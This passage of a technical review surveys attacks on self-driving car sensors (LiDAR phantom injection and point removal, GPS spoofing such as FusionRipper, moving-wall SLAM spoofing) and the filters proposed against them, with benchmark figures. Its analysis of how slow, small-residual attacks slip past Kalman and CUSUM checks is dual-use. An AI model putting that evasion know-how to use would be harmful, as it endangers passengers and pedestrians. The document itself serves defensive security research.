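Xiao and colleagues tested three types of injection attack on three detectors, again using KITTI data. The filter removed at least 70 percent of the phantom cars in most cases. In scenes without an attack, the share of detected cars that were real rose by about 3 to 7 percentage points, because the filter also removed ordinary false detections. For pedestrians, the team reports only this share, which does not measure how many real people the filter deleted. The filter is known to be weaker on distant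 vehicles, for which the network's predictions are often uncertain.

The team accepts that the filter will wrongly delete some objects because they expect tracking to compensate. They say a typical tracker starts a track after 6 consecutive detections and keeps it for 60 frames without one. At 30 frames a second, a new object needs 0.2 seconds of detections to get a track, and the track lasts 2 seconds after detections stop. This works for a car that has been in view for a while, but a pedestrian who has just come out from behind a van has no track yet, and every detection the filter deletes delays the start of one.

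Attackers with full knowledge of the filter designed phantom objects to fool both the detector and the objectness network. The best version of the filter still cut their success rate on PointPillars from 45 to 13 percent.

Xiao and colleagues also added the filter to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and tested it in a simulator. No phantoms got through the filter, compared with 54 percent without it. In a separate set of 15 drives with phantoms, the car braked hard unnecessarily twice without the filter and never with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

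Their comparison of run times is hard to square with what the developers of the older filters measured:

| Filter | Time per sweep, including detection | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ms | |
| Shadow-Catcher | 89 ms | 3 to 20 ms per object |
| CARLO, g only | 503 ms | 5 ms per object |
| CARLO, f only | 2,463 ms | 100 ms per object |
| Objectness check, first version | 1,341 to 1,589 ms | |
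| Objectness check, optimised for Apollo | 42 ms | 9 ms of which is the filter |

The last row comes from Apollo, where detection alone takes 33 milliseconds. The first version of the objectness check scored every column in the scene, while the optimised version scores only columns that contain points and touch a detected object. The same filter can evidently be far too slow or fast enough depending on its implementation, so these times are weak evidence of which method is inherently faster.

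### Why filters for rain and snow let phantoms through

Raindrops and snowflakes return isolated points, and a filter can remove them without knowing anything about cars. Statistical outlier removal, a standard method, computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours. It then deletes the points for which this distance is unusual:

delete the point if its average distance is outside μ ± 1.1·σ

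μ is the mean over the whole cloud and σ the standard deviation.

The filter would start deleting points from a distant pedestrian before it deleted any from a phantom car, because the pedestrian's points are farther apart. If 200 points cover the back of a phantom car, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, they are about 12 centimetres apart. A real pedestrian 45 to 50 metres away returns 16 points, which are about 23 centimetres apart if they cover an area half a metre wide and 1.7 metres high.

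In tests by Xiao and colleagues, outlier removal sometimes stopped slightly more phantoms than the objectness check, by less than 5 percentage points, and it worked best with PointPillars. One possible reason is that a phantom tuned to be just barely detected goes undetected once it loses a few points at its edges. But outlier removal also deleted real points, and the detectors were less precise with it than with the objectness check. Its success varied with the detector and the attack, so a carmaker could not rely on it.

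### Noticing that points are missing

All three phantom filters start from an object that the detector has found. A removal attack hides the object from the detector, so a filter against this attack has to detect that an object is missing.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the earlier test. The method searches the point cloud for empty regions, or shadows, and works back to the obstacle that must have caused each one. The paper reports high accuracy in matching shadows to objects and precise estimates of the obstacle's distance. The method suits attacks that fool the detector but leave the rest of the point cloud alone, because a car that the detector has missed still blocks the beams.

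High-frequency removal is harder to handle because it also wipes out the road around the object. In tests that Takami Sato's team published in 2025, the adaptive version of the attack removed nearly everything in the direction it was aimed at. ATLAS gives the removal rates by the width of the sector under attack:

| Width of the sector | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
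| Points removed | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

The attacker's equipment has to detect the LiDAR's pulse before it can fire, and it sometimes misses the pulse. How often it fires depends on the distance between the LiDAR and the object the attacker wants to hide. A hidden car may therefore reappear occasionally for a sweep, which a tracker can use. The team also found that injecting 1,000 points arranged as a wall was enough to trigger emergency braking.

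An attack that removes the points in a sector 20 degrees wide leaves a gap about 3.5 metres across at a distance of 10 metres, and more than 10 metres across at 30. The attack determines the shape of the gap, so a search for shadows would struggle to locate a car hidden inside it. A filter could detect the gap itself, because dry road close to the vehicle nearly always returns some points. If the filter treated a wedge without points as unknown space rather than free road, the self-driving vehicle would slow down instead of driving into it. Wet asphalt and dark paint also return little light, so this rule would raise false alarms in rain.

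Removing noise first can destroy evidence of jamming. Jamming often leaves scattered points, as in the PULSAR-Net tests, and if a weather filter deletes them, an obvious fault can look like an empty street. The sensor's own processing can also hide an attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attack from 2023 hid real vehicles by exploiting the LiDAR's built-in denoising step. A filter should therefore check for jamming before it removes any noise. This check would be easier if the sensor reported how many echoes it had discarded in each direction.

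### ATLAS and the newer detectors

Most of these results involve detectors from 2021 or earlier and phantoms of at most 200 points. ATLAS, released in June 2026, tests newer detectors against stronger attacks, but without any of the filters described above. It adds simulated attacks to 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of real drives. This produces more than 460,000 point clouds.

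To simulate injection, the team copied points from real vehicles into other scenes to create phantom vehicles. The phantoms had 100 to 200 points in the easy version, 300 to 500 in the medium one and 500 to 1,000 in the hard one. Some kept a fixed distance from the moving car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. Others stood still like parked vehicles, and the car approached them until they were 15 to 20 metres ahead. The simulation modelled occlusion, so a phantom hid whatever was behind it and disappeared behind real objects. To simulate removal, the team deleted points from sectors 10 to 60 degrees wide, at the rates Sato's team had measured. Each attack lasted 32 sweeps, or 3.2 seconds, and was followed by a pause of the same length.

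An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that closely matched the phantom, and a removal succeeded if no box closely matched the real vehicle. The table shows results for the stationary hard phantoms and the 60-degree removal. Precision is the mean average precision without an attack.

| Detector | Sweeps used | Precision | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
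| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The detectors' rankings for resisting removal and for rejecting injected phantoms are almost exact opposites. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors cope better with removal but are more vulnerable to injection.

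The number of sweeps a detector uses explains the table at least as well as its strength does, and seems to matter more. DSVT is nearly as precise as the best detectors on the list, but it uses a single sweep and its results are close to those of the other single-sweep detectors. CenterPoint-4f is much less precise than DSVT but accepts more phantoms. The listed detectors are also not all independent, because both MSF versions and PTT build on the output of CenterPoint-4f, so the sample is effectively smaller than the list.

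The 60-degree removal is among the milder attacks because attacks on wider sectors remove fewer points. At 20 degrees, removal succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time against all nine detectors. The memory in these systems did not compensate when an attack removed all of a car's points.

Injecting phantoms barely changes the standard scores. Under the hard attack, MSF-8f accepted more than half of the phantoms, but its precision fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. Raising the confidence threshold would not solve the problem, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of the phantoms they accepted a confidence score above 0.7.

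The phantoms are also difficult for the filters described earlier. In KITTI, a real car at 15 to 20 metres returns about 400 points, so a phantom with 500 or more is dense enough to pass. If the phantom also hides what is behind it, counting the points behind the box does little to expose it. This is only an estimate, because Waymo's LiDAR differs from KITTI's and nobody has run CARLO or Shadow-Catcher on ATLAS, but it suggests that physical checks are weakest at about the distance at which a car travelling at 50 km/h must start braking.

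### The weight of the latest sweep

One might expect a detector with several sweeps in memory to outvote a single bad one. Zhang and colleagues followed CenterPoint-4f through a 40-degree removal to find out:

| Sweeps under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Only the latest | about 0.47 |
| All four | about 0.9 |
| The three older ones, latest clean | about 0.15 |

One bad sweep, if it was the latest, did about three times as much damage as three older bad sweeps. PTT behaved the same way. Its rate dropped from about 0.85 to 0.10 as soon as one clean sweep arrived, although the other 31 entries in its memory still came from the attack. A detector therefore recovers quickly, and a filter gains most by checking the newest sweep before the detector uses it. Tests across sweeps can then use cleaner data.

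### A training habit that resembles an attack

Zhang and colleagues partly blame a common training method, ground-truth sampling, for detectors' weakness against phantoms. Engineers copy the points of labelled objects from one scene and paste them into another so that the detector trains on more cars per scene. The pasted cars often break the rules of occlusion. A car may have the sparse points of a distant vehicle or stand where a wall should block the view. An injection attack breaks these rules in much the same way, so the detector may have learned to accept the points an attacker injects.

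This is plausible and fits what Sun and colleagues found when they moved sparse cars to the front, but the evidence is indirect. The obvious test would be to train the same detectors with and without pasted objects and compare their success rates, but Zhang and colleagues draw the conclusion from an experiment with memory.

Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) is an input filter that runs before the detector. It predicts which parts of the surroundings should be occupied, averages the prediction with the current reading, and drops points where the result makes occupancy unlikely. LOT was added to PHiM, which processes each sweep in sectors as the LiDAR turns. It predicts each sector from neighbouring sectors in the same sweep, so it cannot use a cyclist's position from a second earlier.

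| Attack | PHiM alone | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, 20° | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Removal, 40° | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Removal, 60° | 86.8% | 82.3% |
| Injection, standing still, medium | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Injection, standing still, hard | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Injection, moving with the car, hard | 28.2% | 27.5% |

LOT made removal attacks less successful at all six widths, but only by 0.03 to 4.6 percentage points, and it made injection attacks more successful in five of the six versions. Zhang and colleagues reason that the cause must lie in training, because errors have no time to build up in memory when an attack happens within one sweep. LOT also raised PHiM's precision on clean data from 49.0 to 54.3, so a simpler explanation is that it made the detector more likely to accept objects of every kind, including phantoms. Both versions were trained on only a twentieth of the Waymo data,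 so the results could change with full training.

All the attacks in ATLAS were simulated, and Zhang and colleagues say tests with real spoofing equipment still have to confirm the rankings. The removal attacks are cleaner than real jamming, and the hard phantoms assume an attacker who can place up to 1,000 points in the shape of a car in consecutive sweeps.

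## Checking readings against motion over time

Cars and pedestrians move smoothly, so a filter can predict where each one should be in the next frame and compare the new reading with that prediction. It can do the same for the vehicle's own position and speed. A phantom object that suddenly appears fails this check, as does a satellite position that jumps ten metres sideways, but errors that grow slowly are much harder to catch.

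### How a Kalman filter tests a reading

Suppose a Kalman filter tracks the distance to the car ahead. It repeats four steps for every reading:

1. Predict. Carry the last estimate forward: x = z₀ + v·Δt. Here z₀ is the last estimate, v is how fast the distance is changing, and Δt is the time since the last reading.
2. Compare. Subtract the prediction from the reading y to get the residual: r = y − x.
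3. Accept or reject. Compute r²/S and reject the reading if the result is above a threshold. S is the variance (the squared standard deviation) that ordinary errors would give the residual. It is the sum of P, the variance of the prediction, and R, the variance of the sensor's own errors.
4. Update. If the reading passes, move the estimate part of the way towards it: z = x + K·r, with K = P/S. Otherwise, use the prediction as the new estimate.

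The threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes how r²/S varies under ordinary noise alone. Noise pushes it above 6.63 in 1 percent of readings and above 3.84 in 5 percent. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.84 as the usual threshold. At 20 readings a second, a threshold of 6.63 rejects a good reading about every five seconds. This does little harm, because the prediction fills the gap.

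Suppose the predicted distance is 20 metres, the residual's standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and the sensor reports 17 metres. Then r is −3 and S is 0.25, so r²/S is 9/0.25 = 36. This is far above 6.63, so the filter rejects the reading. If the reading were true, the car ahead would have jumped 3 metres in a twentieth of a second.

Repeated rejections weaken the test because each prediction made without a new reading is less certain than the one before. S therefore grows, and once it exceeds 1.36, a reading 3 metres off passes. The filter needs this flexibility to recover from a wrong prediction, for example after the car ahead has braked hard, but it may also eventually let a persistent attacker through.

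### A slow attacker and a running total

In the same example, any reading within 1.29 metres of the prediction passes. An attacker who keeps every residual at 0.1 metres gets a test value of 0.04, lower than most genuine readings produce. If K is 0.1, the filter adds a tenth of each residual to its estimate, which shifts the estimate by 1 centimetre per reading, or 2 metres in ten seconds. Each new prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the residuals stay small while the error grows.

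Honest residuals are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, whereas this attacker's all point the same way. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

C = max(0, C₀ + r − b), with an alarm if C > τ

C₀ is the previous total, b is a small allowance that the test subtracts each time, and τ is the limit. A second total, which uses −r, catches drift in the other direction. With b = 0.05 metres and τ = 18 metres, ordinary noise would cause roughly one false alarm an hour in each direction if the errors are independent.

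| Residual in every reading | r²/S | Time until CUSUM alarm | Shift in the estimate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 5.76 | 0.8 s | 1.9 m |
| 0.5 m | 1 | 2 s | 2 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.04 | 18 s | 3.6 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.01 | never | grows by 6 m a minute |

All four attacks pass the single-reading test indefinitely. CUSUM cuts the fastest drift that an attacker can sustain indefinitely without detection from about 2.6 metres a second to 0.1. A slow attack can still do damage, and even a fast one shifts the estimate by almost 2 metres before the alarm. Halving τ would roughly halve those shifts, but false alarms would occur about every 100 seconds instead of every hour.

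No choice of b and τ removes this room entirely. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) explains that a vehicle whose movements software could predict perfectly would not need sensors. Real predictions are slightly off because of wind, road surface and small errors in the model, and an attacker can hide in that margin.

### Predicting readings from the car's own dynamics

A car's steering and acceleration largely determine how it will move next. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its state follows physical laws. A filter can use these laws to predict the readings expected from the positioning and motion sensors.

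SAVIOR does this for drones and ground vehicles. For a car, it uses the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel in the middle:

β = arctan( l_r·tan δ / (l_r + l_f) )

turning rate = v·sin β / l_r

Here δ is the steering angle, v is the speed, and l_r and l_f are the distances from the car's centre of gravity to its rear and front axles. β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Two more equations use the speed and these angles to predict the car's position.

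For a car travelling at 10 metres a second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees and each axle 1.4 metres from the centre of gravity, the formulas give a turning rate of about 18 degrees a second. If an attacker uses sound to make the rotation sensor read zero, the residual is about 18 degrees a second, which is strong evidence that something is wrong.

SAVIOR learns the vehicle's dimensions and similar parameters from recorded drives. On the road, an extended Kalman filter, which can model nonlinear motion, predicts the sensor readings, and a CUSUM test accumulates the differences between the predicted and actual readings. An earlier tool used simpler linear equations and compared errors over fixed time windows. Quinonez and colleagues report that SAVIOR detects more attacks than the earlier tool, sooner and with fewer false alarms. They also found that a stealthy attacker could crash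 a drone without triggering the older kind of check, because its less accurate model meant it had to tolerate larger errors.

SAVIOR ran on a real drone and a model rally car with little extra computing load. Cars in cities face difficulties that those vehicles do not, such as changing passenger loads. The method also needs at least one sensor or actuator signal that the attacker has not altered. It covers only the vehicle's own motion, since nobody can predict from the car's steering that a child will run into the road.

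A prediction can also replace a reading that the filter has rejected. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, tested recovery software on six robotic vehicles, including a real quadrotor and a rover. They report that it prevented crashes during attacks on several sensors. Such recovery is only a temporary measure, because small prediction errors add up while the vehicle drives without the sensor.

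### LiDAR objects that come from nowhere

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a filter, 3D-TC2, that applies prediction to everything around the car. It runs two neural networks side by side. One detects objects in the latest sweep, while the other, MotionNet, uses the previous 20 sweeps to predict an overhead map of the street in which every small cell has a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or background.

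The filter then lays each detected box over the predicted map and counts the labels of the cells inside it. If most cells in a "vehicle" box are labeled "vehicle", the object passes. A phantom that has just appeared is missing from earlier readings, so its cells are usually labeled "background" and the filter flags it.

You et al. placed phantom objects of up to 200 lidar points in front of the car in 362 sweeps from the nuScenes dataset. Their filter caught over 98 percent of the phantom cars that the detectors had accepted, but only 47 to 57 percent of the phantom pedestrians. It takes about 24 milliseconds per sweep, most of which is spent on MotionNet's prediction.

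With the PointPillars detector, the filter caught 95 percent of phantom cyclists, but this result is misleading because a filter that requires a majority of cells to match would also flag most real cyclists. In scenes without an attack, MotionNet gave the matching label to only 1 to 10 percent of the cells in boxes that the detectors labelled as cyclists.

ADoPT avoids both the boxes and the labels. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points themselves:

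1. Estimate how each point moved between successive sweeps.
2. Use these movements to carry the points of the last ten sweeps forward to the present.
3. Lay the new sweep over them and group nearby points into clusters.
4. Delete every cluster that contains at least one old point, since something was already there.
5. Treat the remaining clusters, made only of new points, as a possible injection.

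The first step is vulnerable, because the software looks for movements that make the old sweep fit the new one. If the new sweep contains a phantom, the best fit can drag real points towards it. ADoPT therefore minimises two errors together:

L = α·(mismatch between the sweeps) + β·(differences in movement within a cluster)

The team set the weights α and β to 1 and 2. The second term makes the points of one object move together, so a phantom cannot easily pull a few points away from a real car.

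Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and with CARLO, the filter that counts points behind a box. The table gives the percentage of sweeps that each filter flagged.

| Filter | No attack | Phantom car | Phantom cyclist | Phantom pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
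| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked sweeps about equally often, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. It had done far better in its developers' tests, which used a LiDAR with 64 rows instead of the 32 here. ADoPT was clearly the best of the three, especially for pedestrians. Even so, it raised false alarms in 4.5 percent of sweeps, or about one every two seconds at ten sweeps a second.

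In tests with phantom cars of at most 64 points, ADoPT caught 85.4 percent of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of clean sweeps. Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering settings separately for small and large phantoms to get the best results on each. A carmaker would not know in advance which size to prepare for, so the results for both sizes are probably somewhat optimistic.

Speed is the larger obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process each sweep on a 2018 graphics card, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in that time. With fewer points it took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87 percent of its accuracy. A newer card would help, but it would have to be about 20 times as fast to keep up with a LiDAR that makes ten sweeps a second.

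Both teams tested phantoms that appeared in a single sweep. In a longer attack, a phantom that ADoPT misses once becomes part of the history, and ADoPT then has old points to match it with. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as the filter finds them to keep them out of the history, but this depends on catching the phantom the first time.

### Does it move like a pedestrian?

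An adversarial patch can make a camera's detector label a car as a person without changing how the car moves. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues published in 2023, uses this mismatch. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, infers the kind of object from only the positions and sizes of its bounding box in successive frames. If the detector labels the object a person but the box changes as a car's would, the filter raises an alarm.

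*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 attacks that made cars look like pedestrians to YOLOv3, an older detector. PercepGuard's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781. The paper's own defence, which adds protective patches to the image, performed about as well, scoring 0.812 to 0.834.

PercepGuard does much worse when the label is right and only the position is wrong. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attackers shifted bounding boxes slightly to make the software predict a wrong path for another vehicle. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, because the vehicle was still labeled as a car and still moved like one.

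An attacker can also design the movement to look natural. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack that makes a person-following camera system misjudge its distance from the target. The attackers took PercepGuard's check into account, and it flagged only 2.8 percent of cases on average, using boxes from the last ten frames. An earlier evaluation had found a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on ordinary driving scenes, so an alarm was not evidence of this attack. The tests did not involve cars, but the weakness is in the method, which accepts any path that suits the label.

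The camera detector that Sahu and colleagues built in 2026 works without boxes. It learns how the views of overlapping cameras normally fit together and how much they change from one frame to the next. But it compares only two frames, so an attack that starts faintly and strengthens over several seconds might never produce a suspicious change.

### What a reactive system gives up

A purely reactive system would need some memory to run any of these checks, and the amount depends on the check. A Kalman filter summarizes all past readings in an estimate and its variance, and CUSUM adds one running total per direction. Both fit Gat's exception to the rule against memory in the lowest layer of control. 3D-TC2 keeps 20 sweeps, or about a second of data. ADoPT normally keeps ten, though it did nearly as well with two.

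The filter's delay is harder to reduce than its memory use, because when an object first appears, the filter has no earlier readings to base a prediction on. It must either wait for more frames while the car drives on or risk rejecting a child who has just stepped out from behind a van. The tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT don't measure how often these filters reject people who have just come into view.

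You et al. accept that their filter will sometimes be wrong and say the car should then prioritize avoiding a collision. This is sensible, but a car that brakes for every doubtful object gains little protection from phantom objects.

Using earlier readings also gives attackers a new target. The filter compares each reading with an estimate built from earlier ones, so an attacker who corrupts the estimate can cause the filter to reject accurate readings.

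### Pulling a position estimate off course

Many self-driving systems estimate their position with a Kalman filter that combines satellite positioning, an inertial sensor and a LiDAR locator, which matches each sweep to a detailed map. Engineers long expected this sensor fusion to protect against false satellite signals, because the other sensors' readings would outweigh them. Shen, Won and colleagues tested this on Baidu Apollo's positioning software, which was already used in robotaxis in China and normally had an error of about 5 centimetres.

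The fusion usually worked. Apollo's filter received one satellite position a second and five LiDAR positions in between, so the LiDAR quickly corrected any false shift. In simulated drives without sensor noise, the best possible ten-second attack moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres.

A real recording from Sunnyvale, California, gave a different result. In 76 percent of its ten-second windows, even the best attack could not move the estimate by 0.9 metres, the distance needed to push a car off a local road. In another 14 percent, it moved the estimate by more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially.

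The cause was the filter's uncertainty. The gain K rises with P, the variance of the prediction, so an uncertain filter gives more weight to each satellite reading. If the LiDAR locator is also uncertain, it corrects less of the shift. Once the error is large enough, the correct LiDAR readings fail the chi-square test. With the standard deviation of 0.5 metres from the earlier example, an estimate that is 1.5 metres off gives a true reading a test value of 9, and the filter rejects it. Only the false satellite signal then guides the vehicle. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

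An attacker cannot observe the filter's uncertainty directly, but can observe how the car responds. In FusionRipper, the team's attack, a vehicle follows the target car and sends it satellite signals with a small, constant sideways offset. If the car drifts almost to the edge of its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker starts increasing the offset every second. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false shift, so if the estimate is a metre too far to the right, the controller steers the car a metre to the left.

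The Sunnyvale recording shows how much the waiting matters. The table gives the success rates of attacks that could last up to two minutes:

| Method | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset from the start | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

On all six recordings, the attack succeeded in at least 97 percent of attempts to make the car leave the road and 91.3 percent of attempts to make it enter the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. These figures use the best offset and growth rate for each recording, which an attacker would not know. With settings chosen from practice runs on other roads, success rates averaged 84.2 and 80.7 percent.

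The evidence comes from recordings and a simulator, not from attacks on a real car on a road. In the simulator, the complete Apollo system steered into a barrier and a stop sign. Apollo's filter was the only industrial-quality one available to the team, so other companies' systems may be more or less vulnerable.

Apollo used the single-reading test. A CUSUM test might catch the first stage of the attack, because the constant offset is always in the same direction. But with only one satellite reading a second, the total would grow slowly, and the attack needs only about 30 seconds. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate with the lane markings in the camera image, an idea that *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) develops into a defence. Even after detecting the attack, the car would still lack a reliable position, and it might have to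 stop in its lane because it could not locate the roadside.

### Checking LiDAR positioning against dead reckoning

LiDAR positioning, which could correct false satellite signals, is itself open to attack. Many robots and vehicles use SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map while tracking the vehicle's position on it. It lines up each new LiDAR sweep with earlier ones to compute how far the vehicle has moved. Streets with many walls and corners seemed safe, because their many real points would outweigh a few false ones.

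*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) showed that a moving false wall can pass a simple check of this kind. A laser beside the route injects the wall and repeatedly changes its distance from the vehicle. SLAM software filters out a point if the nearest match in the earlier data is too far away, and the attack did the most damage when the wall moved just slowly enough to pass this filter. With a limit of 1 metre per sweep, the most damaging speed was 9.8 metres a second, or about 98 centimetres per sweep at ten sweeps a second.

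In simulations on recorded drives, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of attempts, compared with 22.8 percent for a stationary wall. In a real indoor test, the attack succeeded nearly every time against three SLAM programs. The LiDAR was an old model, the Velodyne VLP-16, and Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on newer models that randomize their firing times or fingerprint their pulses.

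Their defence, ISD-SLAM, relies on dead reckoning. This means adding up the vehicle's own movements, as its inertial sensors and wheels measure them, to work out where it is now. A laser that alters the point cloud does not affect these measurements. The defence works as follows:

1. Compare the direction and speed of travel according to SLAM with those from dead reckoning.
2. Combine the two differences into one score: D = w₁·(direction error) + w₂·(speed error).
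3. If D is above a threshold, discard the SLAM position and navigate by dead reckoning.
4. When the attack ends, restart SLAM and attach the new track to the position from before the attack.

In two simulated test drives, 96 percent of the alarms were correct and the filter detected 97 percent of the errors that the attack caused. The team had chosen the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold on a different route and did not adjust them for the tests. The sudden position errors largely disappeared when the filter was running. Unlike an earlier defence from the same group, the filter does not need the LiDAR's raw waveforms, so a carmaker could add it to an ordinary sensor.

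These results cover one SLAM program and an attack that causes abrupt errors. Nagata and colleagues did not test a slower attack that keeps D below the threshold, much as FusionRipper keeps its first offset small. They also say that good weights are hard to choose for an unknown route, which is a serious limitation for a car that has to drive anywhere in a city.

Dead reckoning is only a short-term fallback. If the accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it, the estimated position is off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 10 metres after twenty. Wheel sensors reduce this error but are less accurate when the wheels slip on wet or icy roads. The restart step can add another error because it assumes the vehicle kept a constant velocity between the detection of the attack and the restart. If a car brakes at 3 m/s² during a two-second gap, the estimate places it 6 metres too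 far ahead, which in a city could put it on the far side of a pedestrian crossing.

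## Checking one sensor against another

When an object first appears, a filter has no earlier frames to compare it with, but a second sensor can already confirm or contradict it. A car can combine sensors through fusion, which blends their readings into one estimate, or through a cross-check, which compares the readings and raises an alarm if they disagree. Most fusion software does some of each. A false reading can distort the blended estimate, but a cross-check can catch it if the other sensor disagrees.

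### Averages and medians

Suppose a LiDAR, a radar and a camera all measure the distance to a car 20 metres ahead. A common way to fuse the readings is to weight each one, y, by the sensor's accuracy:

z = Σ(y/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²)

Here σ is the size of the sensor's typical error. In the last column of the table, an attacker makes the LiDAR report 40 metres.

| Sensor | Typical error | Weight | No attack | LiDAR attacked |
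|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.1 m | 100 | 20.0 m | 40.0 m |
| Radar | 0.2 m | 25 | 20.2 m | 20.2 m |
| Camera | 1 m | 1 | 19.0 m | 19.0 m |
| Weighted average | | | 20.0 m | 35.9 m |
| Median | | | 20.0 m | 20.2 m |

The LiDAR gets 79 percent of the weight because it is normally the most accurate sensor. It keeps that weight under attack, since σ describes only ordinary errors, and the software places the car almost 16 metres too far away. The median, or middle reading, barely moves. When one of the three readings is false, the median always lies between the other two, here 19 and 20.2 metres. In normal driving, the median is somewhat less accurate than the weighted average, because the middle reading often comes from a less accurate sensor.

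A cross-check compares the sensors in pairs. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest dividing the difference between two distances by the sum of the sensors' typical errors:

e = |y₁ − y₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

In the example, e is 66 for the LiDAR and radar, 19 for the LiDAR and camera, and 1 for the radar and camera. Both large conflicts involve the LiDAR, so a filter can reject the LiDAR reading and average the other two, which gives 20.2 metres.

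### Why two sensors cannot settle a conflict

With only the LiDAR and the radar, the filter would find the same conflict but could not tell which sensor was wrong. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general limit of this kind. If an attacker can make q out of p sensors report anything at all, no method can be sure of recovering the true state unless

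q < p/2

If one sensor reports a distance of 20 metres and another reports 40, either could be false. If four sensors split two against two, either pair could be false. If two sensors agree and a third differs, and only one sensor is false, it must be the third.

The exact condition covers any two different states of the road and vehicle. If z is the difference between them, then

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ supp(CA²z) ∪ …| > 2q for every z other than zero

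C converts a state into sensor readings, A advances the state by one time step, and supp lists the sensors whose readings would differ between two states. Any two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors, where q is the number of sensors the attacker can falsify. If they differ on only 2q, the attacker can falsify half of those sensors and leave data that fit both states equally well.

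A vehicle can tolerate one false sensor out of three and two out of five, but a fourth sensor doesn't improve on three, because false sensors must be fewer than half of the total. Two successive distance readings reveal a speed that one reading does not, but collecting more readings doesn't raise this limit. Detecting that something is wrong is easier, because a single accurate sensor is enough to conflict with the false ones.

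A filter can look for false sensors by searching for the smallest set that, if false, would explain the data. This search can become extremely slow with many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues also analyse a faster method that minimises the total size of the mismatches instead of the number of mismatched sensors. When the sensors all measure the same distance, this method gives the median of their readings.

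### How real sensors differ from the model

The proof assumes noiseless sensors, a system that follows known linear equations, and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. It also counts only sensors whose readings depend on the quantity in question. A car with a camera, a radar and a LiDAR has three ways to measure the distance to a van but only one way to read the colour of a traffic light, and a second radar would not add another.

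Adding more cameras may not help either, because a patch that fools the detector behind one camera will often fool the same detector behind another. Three cameras that use the same detector may therefore be no harder to fool than one.

Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. A LiDAR beam can pass through a window that the camera shows as a solid surface, and a pedestrian returns only a weak radar echo. If two sensors take their readings 50 milliseconds apart, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 70 centimetres between the two readings. The filter has to tolerate such differences, and an attacker can hide a false reading within that tolerance.

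The hardest disagreements are those in which one sensor detects an object and the other detects nothing. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of pedestrians, independently of the other:

| Rule for accepting an object | To add a phantom, an attacker must fool | To hide a pedestrian, an attacker must fool | Pedestrians missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | both | either one | 9.75% |
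| One sensor is enough | either one | both | 0.25% |

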